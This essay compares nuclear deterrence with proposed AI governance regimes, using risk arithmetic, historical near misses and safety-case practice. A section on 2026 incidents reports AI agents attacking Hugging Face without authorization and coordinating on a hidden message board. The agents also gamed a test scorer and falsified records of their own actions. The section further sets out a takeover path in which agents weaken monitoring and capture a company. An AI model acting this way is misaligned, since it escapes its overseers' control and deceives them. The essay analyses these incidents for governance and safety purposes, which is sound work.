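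Time to respond was the great advantage of survivable nuclear forces. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses this as the size of the prize that would make a first strike worthwhile:

*V** = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*)/*π*.

Here *π* is the chance that the strike disarms the enemy, *D* is the damage from retaliation if it doesn't, and *I* is the fixed cost of acting. Suppose *I* is 1 and *D* is 100. With an even chance of disarming the enemy, a prize worth 102 justifies an attack. If the chance is only 10 percent, the prize must be worth 910, and doubling the damage raises that to 1,810. Waiting therefore becomes more attractive when the enemy's forces are harder to destroy or its retaliation would do more damage.

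The same paper finds no such protection in a race to AGI. It assumes that the first country to build an obedient AGI will completely dominate all others, so the loser has no second strike. Under that assumption, waiting does not reduce the danger of a global catastrophe. The result depends heavily on complete dominance, which Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt, partly because very rapid AI progress would make it more likely that no government keeps control of the leading systems. If they are right, a country that falls behind has more time than the formula implies, but the fourth condition becomes more important.

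MAD could work entirely through people because warheads do not choose their own targets or resist orders to stand down. The threat of retaliation frightened governments, and they restrained their forces. If an AI system escapes its developer's control, the government responsible for it may be just as frightened but unable to stop it. Punishing that government would achieve nothing, and bombing the data centre where the system was trained would not help if copies were running elsewhere.

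Small failures of control have already happened. The *Foreign Affairs* essay cites disclosures by OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that advanced models had left their test environments and gained unauthorized access to the internet. These failures have not caused large-scale damage so far. A threat against governments might have made the developers more careful, but it could not have influenced the models.

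*The jackpot jinx or why superintelligence strategy is wrong* argues that the case for MAIM wrongly treats AI as a weapon or tool that people can fully control. This criticism is only partly fair, because Hendrycks and colleagues count a rival's loss of control among the dangers that would provoke sabotage. But their regime can restrain a project only while its developers are still in charge.

If an AI system escaped human control, governments would have to disable it or deter it directly. To deter it, they would need to know what it wanted, have the power to take that away, and convince it that they would. They might be able to make such a threat for as long as AI systems need power stations and chip factories that people run. The threat would weaken as machines took over that work.

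Governments could also hand decisions to AI systems on purpose. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) set frontier language models against each other in simulated nuclear crises. The researchers could follow the effect of 268 nuclear-level actions. The opposing model de-escalated after only 25 percent of them, and after only 18 percent of those at the threshold for tactical nuclear weapons. The few successful threats came from models that had already shown they would follow through. The models had no cities to lose and may have treated the crisis as a game, so the experiment is weak evidence about real nuclear command. But it gives no reason to expect AI systems to share the fear that MAD relied on.

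### A lucky regime and its successor

One lucky escape does not prove that the next design is bad. If a driver falls asleep at the wheel and wakes up unharmed, that is a reason not to let him drive at night, but no reason to doubt the next car he buys. Similarly, the badly wired alarm at Volk Field is no reason to distrust an AI treaty, but the readiness of anxious people to believe an alarm may be.

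In the model, this objection means that the 40 percent stays the same unless someone can name a failure mode that both regimes share. Concluding that nuclear survival was luck then brings confidence back to the level that the AI regime's own merits justify. That level could be quite high if the regime's designers have studied how the nuclear one failed.

The same reasoning limits how much we can infer about an AI regime if nuclear survival was by design. Hatz notes that Zaidi and Dafoe raise the problem of learning from a single case, and that Toby Ord, a philosopher who studied the Manhattan Project, points out that history offers no direct counterfactuals. One regime's survival, whether by design or by luck, doesn't prove whether the next will succeed or fail.

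### Compared with no regime

Whether a regime with a 46 percent chance of holding is worth having depends on what would happen without it. Suppose the world has a 40 percent chance of developing AI safely with no regime, 80 percent with a regime that holds, and 20 percent with one that breaks down, perhaps because a failed threat leads to war. The regime is then worth having if its chance of holding is above one in three. Lowering confidence from 56 to 46 percent makes the regime less valuable but doesn't change the decision.

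With other numbers, the same fall in confidence can change whether a regime is worth adopting. If the chance of safety is 45 percent with no regime and only 10 percent after a breakdown, the regime needs a better than even chance of holding to be worth adopting, and the fall in confidence takes it below that threshold. The verdict that nuclear survival was luck therefore matters most for regimes that fail violently. A voluntary testing agreement that collapses may leave its members roughly where they started, but a failed sabotage regime could leave two nuclear powers at war.

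Hendrycks and Khoja call deterrence "our best option", which is a comparative claim. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum are less sure. They accept that both MAIM and an unrestrained race would risk nuclear escalation, but they can't determine which risk is greater.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also examine whether racing makes sense. Its supporters see something like a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do, while a country that races alone gets 4 and leaves its rival with 0. Racing is then the better choice whatever the rival does. After allowing for catastrophic risks and the possibility that winning doesn't bring domination, they lower the payoff for a mutual race to 1 and for racing alone to 3.

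On these revised numbers, a country gains nothing by racing against a rival that holds back, but racing still gives it a payoff of 1 instead of 0 against a rival that races. Restraint is therefore better only if it makes the rival less likely to race, as Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it would. If a rival is 90 percent likely to race against a country that races, racing has an expected payoff of 1.2, and restraint does better only if it brings the rival's chance of racing below 60 percent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against giving weight to the exact payoffs, but the example shows how a regime can help. If inspections or penalties lower the rival's chance of racing from 70 to 50 percent, restraint becomes the better choice, even for a government that doubts the regime will last.

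### Survival without a regime

The world might also get through without any of these regimes. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, describe four main ways in which humanity could survive AI over the next few thousand years:

- Scientific barriers keep AI from becoming extremely powerful (technical plateau).
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so (cultural plateau).
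- Extremely powerful AI has goals that give it no reason to destroy us (alignment).
- People reliably detect and disable systems that do want to destroy us (oversight).

Of the routes to survival, only the ban is a regime like those discussed here. Cappelen and colleagues estimate the chance of destruction by multiplying the chances that each route fails, given that the earlier ones have failed. Removing the ban from their calculation shows how much it lowers that estimate.

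| Chance that each route works | Chance of destruction with all four routes | Without the ban |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 6% | 12.5% |
| 10% | 66% | 73% |

Someone who is optimistic about the other routes therefore loses little by doing without a ban. But each of those routes has difficulties. AI systems might overcome scientific barriers by improving themselves, and millions of systems at roughly human level could be dangerous without any superintelligence. Even AI with harmless goals might compete with people for resources or resist their control. Oversight depends on fallible people, detectors and off switches, and small risks accumulate over thousands of years, much as a constant annual risk of nuclear war would.

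Cappelen and colleagues also mention a story of "incredible good luck", in which powerful AI systems try to destroy humanity and fail every time. They consider this increasingly unlikely over the long run, because humanity would have to be lucky again and again. People who attribute nuclear survival to luck have the same reason not to count on surviving the next seventy years.

Alignment and oversight may also need a regime to give them time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think deterrence could slow AI development enough for researchers to find better safety methods. They add that it might encourage governments to train AI systems to prevail over their adversaries, which could make those systems more inclined to seek power. The net effect is unclear, but the routes that seem to need no regime partly depend on one, except a technical plateau, which would protect us however governments behaved.

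How people interpret near misses also affects the chance of a ban. Cappelen and colleagues think an AI accident, or even a near-accident, might persuade governments to stop dangerous research. According to the *Foreign Affairs* essay, the recent escapes from test environments probably won't create lasting political pressure on their own, because they are remote from most people's lives. If officials also describe each escape as proof that the safeguards work, that pressure will be even weaker.

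In one of Cappelen and colleagues' examples, a ban has a 30 percent chance of success and the other routes to survival have 5 to 20 percent, so the chance of destruction is 48 percent. If the verdict that nuclear survival was luck lowered the ban's chance to 20 percent, the chance of destruction would rise to 55 percent. For someone who gives every route a 50 percent chance, the same 10-point drop in the ban's chance would raise the chance of destruction only from 6.25 to 7.5 percent.

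## If luck did part of the work, how should an AI regime be built and judged?

Someone who thinks luck helped the world through the nuclear era should want an AI regime to depend on luck for as short a time as possible. An annual risk of 1 percent, Hellman's estimate for nuclear war, compounds to 5 percent over five years and 57 percent over 85. The table gives the highest constant annual risk that keeps the total below 10 percent or 1 percent.

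| Length of the regime | For a total risk under 10% | For a total risk under 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 2.1% a year | 0.2% a year |
| 20 years | 0.5% a year | 0.05% a year |
| 50 years | 0.2% a year | 0.02% a year |
| 85 years | 0.12% a year | 0.012% a year |

A regime with a 2 percent annual risk could therefore be acceptable as a bridge to something better but unacceptable as a permanent arrangement. If its members set it up for five years and then renewed it three times for five years each, the total risk would rise from just under 10 percent to 33 percent, though no single renewal would look reckless. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, had an initial term of 25 years, and its members made it permanent in 1995.

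So the regime needs a stated end, but a fixed date is risky. If members know the limits will lapse on a certain day, each has reason to prepare for the race that follows, and suspicion about those preparations could break the regime early. It is safer to hand over to a successor, such as the verified regime that Hendrycks and Khoja want as MAIM's replacement. The members would have to start building the successor at once and agree beforehand what happens if it isn't ready.

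A treaty meant to last for decades, such as MIRI's draft, needs an annual risk near 0.2 percent, or one that starts higher and falls quickly. If the annual risk started at 2 percent and fell by a third each year, the total risk would stay within the 10 percent limit however long the treaty lasted.

### Counting crises instead of years

Annual rates can mislead when most of the danger comes from crises. Hellman suggests that analysts might focus on how often major crises occur, because there has been at least one major crisis but no nuclear war. He also thinks the world would have to be extremely lucky to survive more than a few crises like the one over Cuba. If each carried a one-in-three chance of war, the lower of Kennedy's odds, the chance of surviving five would be 13 percent.

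The nuclear powers have had one crisis on that scale in about seventy years. An AI regime that had one a year, each with a 10 percent chance of disaster, would face a 41 percent chance of at least one disaster over five years. Fast progress could bring crises that often, because each advance may give a government a new reason to fear waiting. For example, a rival's model might turn out to be unexpectedly capable, or analysts might find a data centre they can't explain.

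Suppose that ten such advances lie between today's systems and superintelligence, and that each brings a crisis with a 10 percent chance of disaster. The total risk is 65 percent whether the advances take thirty years or three. But slower progress leaves time to fix weaknesses between crises. If each crisis led to changes that halved the danger of the next, the total would fall to 19 percent.

The hotline between Washington and Moscow was a repair of this kind. During the Cuban missile crisis, the Americans needed nearly twelve hours to receive and decode one of Khrushchev's letters. The two governments agreed to set up a direct line in June 1963, eight months after the crisis. The magazine editor Jess Gorkin had publicly proposed such a line in 1960. An earlier warning had also come in October 1961, when American and Soviet tanks faced each other in Berlin. Hellman notes that each tank commander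 had the ability, though not the authority, to start a firefight.

Governments installed the hotline, a cheap safeguard that somebody had already thought of, only after they had survived the worst crisis. They then had years to benefit from it. If crises had come every month, each with a 10 percent chance of disaster, the eight-month wait for the hotline would have carried a 57 percent risk. An AI regime should therefore start with the safeguards people already know about, including direct lines between the officials who would have to interpret an alarm.

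The Cuban missile crisis also shows the risk of drawing redlines. On 4 September 1962, Kennedy publicly warned the Soviet Union against putting offensive missiles in Cuba. A week later, Moscow warned that an attack on Cuba would begin a war. When the missiles appeared, Kennedy told his advisers that it made no difference whether a missile came from the Soviet Union or from 90 miles away. He regretted his earlier warning, saying, "Last month I should have said we don't care." An AI regime needs limits, but its members could first respond to a breach with something easy to reverse, such as an inspection or a temporary halt.

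### What failure rate is acceptable?

The 10 percent limit in the table is only an example, and American military planners of the 1950s used a far stricter standard for accidental nuclear explosions. A 1955 Army study matched each flood, earthquake and tornado from fifty years of American history with a nuclear yield that would have done similar harm. It inferred the standard from the nation's survival, reasoning that a country that had survived these disasters could also survive accidental explosions of the same size at the same rate.

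Hellman's *Comments on and Analysis of 1957 Sandia Report* reconstructs the calculation from a later report that used the study's figures. In peacetime, the acceptable rate was one accident in 100,000 years for weapons above 10 megatons and one in 125 years for weapons of 1 to 10 kilotons. Hellman then applies the same method to deterrence. Natural disasters kill about 500 Americans a year, so a nuclear war that killed 100 million would be acceptable only at odds of 1 in 200,000 a year. In a shorter version for the Federation of American Scientists, he put the actual risk at least 100 times higher, and possibly 1,000 times.

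Hellman does not endorse the standard and suspects that its authors were careless. Given the benchmark of 500 deaths a year, their limit for the largest weapons implies that one accidental explosion would kill 50 million Americans, about a third of the population at the time. The 1957 report also expressed doubt that the public would treat a nuclear accident like an earthquake, because people would blame the military and the scientists. People would surely also blame AI developers for an accident caused by AI.

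Applying the same method to AI gives a similar figure. Natural disasters kill very roughly 50,000 people a year worldwide, so an AI disaster that killed all eight billion of us would be acceptable at a probability of about 1 in 160,000 a year. A regime with a 2 percent annual chance of failure could meet this standard only if fewer than one failure in 3,000 led to such a disaster. As with nuclear deterrence, no realistic record could be long enough to prove that.

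The natural-disaster standard is therefore useless for deciding whether to enter a regime, but it does show that a risk of 2 percent a year is too high to call a regime safe. Such a regime can be justified only by comparison with the alternatives, so the case for it weakens as soon as a better one appears.

### The near misses of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing the agents' cybersecurity skills and had not authorized the attack. Researchers from two nonprofits, METR and Redwood Research, investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had shared an unauthorized message board, and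 that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked so that they could fool it.

The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* describes two months in which agents broke through several systems and then reached Hugging Face, without anyone realizing what they were doing. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) says that on 16 September OpenAI disclosed six more incidents and a new internal process for reporting safety problems.

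OpenAI responded by pausing work several times. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company stopped internal use of a model built for long tasks after it failed in ways that earlier tests had not caught. Staff turned those failures into new tests before restoring limited access. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding successful behaviour) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's largest planned run stayed on hold for longer.

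In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. The company resumed training on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

None of this caused a catastrophe, so the incidents, like the nuclear near misses, can be read as survival by design or by luck. The best evidence that safeguards worked is how much faster OpenAI noticed the September breach. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitoring system flagged it within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI also replayed the records of the July incident through its new system, which raised an alert more than 30 hours before the agents had breached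 Hugging Face.

Both results come from OpenAI itself. The replay is the weaker evidence, because the company improved the system after learning what had happened in July. The September event was new, but it was only one trial, and by Laplace's rule a safeguard that has worked once still has a one in three chance of failing the next time.

The July attack fits the luck reading better. Wijk and colleagues think activity against Hugging Face fell because many agents' runs ended and the agents weren't getting useful results, neither of which required anyone to recognize the attack. The agents also researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions, and about 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained small falsifications. It was lucky that, in the cases the investigators saw, the agents wanted to deceive the scorer and not people. Cotra (2026), in *The Hugging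 Face attack surprised me*, thinks they could easily have been much more secretive if they had been trying to fool human investigators.

In both incidents, the barrier meant to contain the agents failed. The difference between July and September was the monitoring behind it, which deserves some credit but may still have gaps. In October, METR and Redwood disclosed that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses inside OpenAI, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. The Straits Times reports that OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses affecting its production safeguards, but that the reviewers had not verified this.

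Cotra also writes that, compared with the cheating of six months earlier, the July attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". This is a judgment of how close the attack came to a takeover, not of how likely a takeover is. In the path she has in mind, which resembles one of Hellman's accident chains, agents establish a hidden presence inside an AI company, bring in newer models, weaken the monitoring, and gain control of the company as it hands them more of its work. They might then seize power from governments that depend on them. The July agents were willing to cooperate, as this path requires, but nobody has seen its later steps. Cotra expects agents to be able to take the first step within about six months, and she is not sure that the next warning will be as clear. If she is right, a fall in reported incidents could mean either that models behave better or that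 they hide their behaviour better.

Acting on a false alarm is less dangerous for AI developers than it would have been for the officers who handled nuclear alarms. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI expects its teams to pause an activity if an alert suggests a serious breach and they can't show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. A needless pause wastes computing time, whereas a needless nuclear launch could have started a war, so developers can use much more sensitive alarms. A regime would lose this advantage if it answered an unresolved alarm by attacking a rival's data centre.

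### Evidence to collect before relying on a regime

Detection is the easiest part of a regime to test. Governments could have teams hide clusters of chips or mock training runs and see how often inspectors find them. If inspectors found all of 300 hidden projects, governments could be 95 percent confident that they miss fewer than 1 percent. Finding 18 out of 20 would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from 68 to 99 percent. The tests would also have to be realistic, because finding a badly hidden site is little evidence that inspectors would catch a determined violator.

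Inspectors also need to know their rate of false alarms. Suppose one site in a hundred is forbidden, and inspectors flag 90 percent of forbidden sites and 5 percent of lawful ones. Only about 15 percent of the flagged sites would then be forbidden. That is enough to justify a second inspection, but a government that bombed every flagged site would usually hit a lawful one.

Developers can test their own monitoring in a similar way. Before resuming training in October, OpenAI had teams of agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and The Straits Times reports that the agents found flaws the company had not known about. However, a model may behave differently when it recognizes that it is being tested. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI recommends that developers track whether a model recognizes tests and set thresholds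 for blocking it.

Exercises can test the people who would have to respond, but they are most useful for finding routine orders that become dangerous in a crisis. On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban crisis, an American U-2 pilot got lost over the Arctic on an intelligence flight that nobody had cancelled, and flew deep into Soviet airspace. Hellman recounts that the fighters sent to protect him carried nuclear-armed missiles, because the Air Force had replaced their ordinary ones during the alert. An AI regime might have a similar problem if, say, an intelligence agency kept probing a rival's data centres while diplomats were trying to settle a dispute about them.

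Exercises can also alarm the other side. In October 1962, the United States planned a large exercise to rehearse invading an island ruled by an imaginary dictator called Ortsac, Castro spelled backwards. Hellman counts it among the signs that convinced Castro a real invasion was coming. Castro then suggested that Khrushchev strike the United States first. A secret rehearsal of sabotage could similarly alarm a rival AI power, so members would do better to practise inspections and emergency calls together.

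Incident reports would show how a regime's safeguards perform between exercises, but only if someone independent can check the reports. Congressman Suhas Subramanyam called the July attack unprecedented, then told The Indian Express that he couldn't be sure because companies still report such incidents voluntarily. OpenAI limited most of the METR and Redwood investigation to one week of activity and could remove non-public information from the published account. Wijk and colleagues took no payment and say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it.

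The investigators also needed an AI model to read the huge volume of records, and the one they used was among those involved in the attack. They didn't notice it lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had, according to Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026). The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants investigators to establish which safeguards were active, whether agents tried to deceive people, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. Such an investigation could take weeks or months, so if crises came every few weeks, investigators might still be working on one when the next began.

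A regime should not treat a low number of reports as proof of safety. American pilots have reported their own mistakes to a NASA programme since 1976, partly because reporting gives them some protection from penalties. If AI companies expected every report to bring a fine or a foreign threat, they would report less, and the record would look better only because problems went unreported.

A *safety case* brings such evidence together in a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026). On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI called full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for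 aviation or nuclear power.

OpenAI's initial guidelines covered training models to behave as intended, containing them and monitoring them, but not deploying them. By 18 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) said the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and then to public release. OpenAI makes these decisions itself, overseen by a committee of its foundation's board.

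In 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but an official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people who prepared it had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe anyway, because the type had flown successfully for thirty years. A safety case for an AI regime could fail in the same way if it relied mainly on the absence of nuclear war as evidence.

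A better case for trusting an AI regime would rest on claims that tests can refute. For example, the claims might be that inspectors will find a forbidden project at least six months before it becomes dangerous, and that no member will use force over a false alarm. Outside critics could test these claims by looking for hidden projects that inspectors missed, or by running exercises to see whether a member would attack over a false alarm.

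### The cost of waiting for proof

Supporters of a quick agreement can reply that the unregulated race has passed none of these tests. If governments reject every unproven regime, the race will continue. Suppose the race carries a 5 percent annual risk of disaster and an untested regime carries 3 percent, and that a test programme would reduce the regime's risk to 2 percent.

| Choice | Total risk over five years |
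|---|---|
| Race throughout | 23% |
| Race for two years while testing, then adopt the regime | 15% |
| Adopt the regime now and never test it | 14% |
| Race for one year while testing, then adopt the regime | 12% |
| Adopt the regime now and test it during the first year | 11% |

On these numbers, waiting two years for proof is slightly worse than never testing, which supports the reply. The best choice is to adopt the regime at once and test it while it runs, as long as the untested regime is safer than the race. That assumption is reasonable for incident reporting or inspections, but much less so for sabotage, where one mistaken attack could start a war. If that danger gave an untested sabotage regime an 8 percent risk in its first year, adopting it at once would bring the total risk to 15 percent, and waiting a year would be better.

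Governments can also adopt a regime without relying on it fully. While the tests continue, they can keep watching one another and protecting their own infrastructure. But they may stop testing once the regime seems to work, especially if tests are expensive. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the model use it covers, and a company racing its competitors will want to cut that expense. A provisional regime should therefore name its testers and set a deadline, after which its limits on AI development tighten unless the tests have succeeded.
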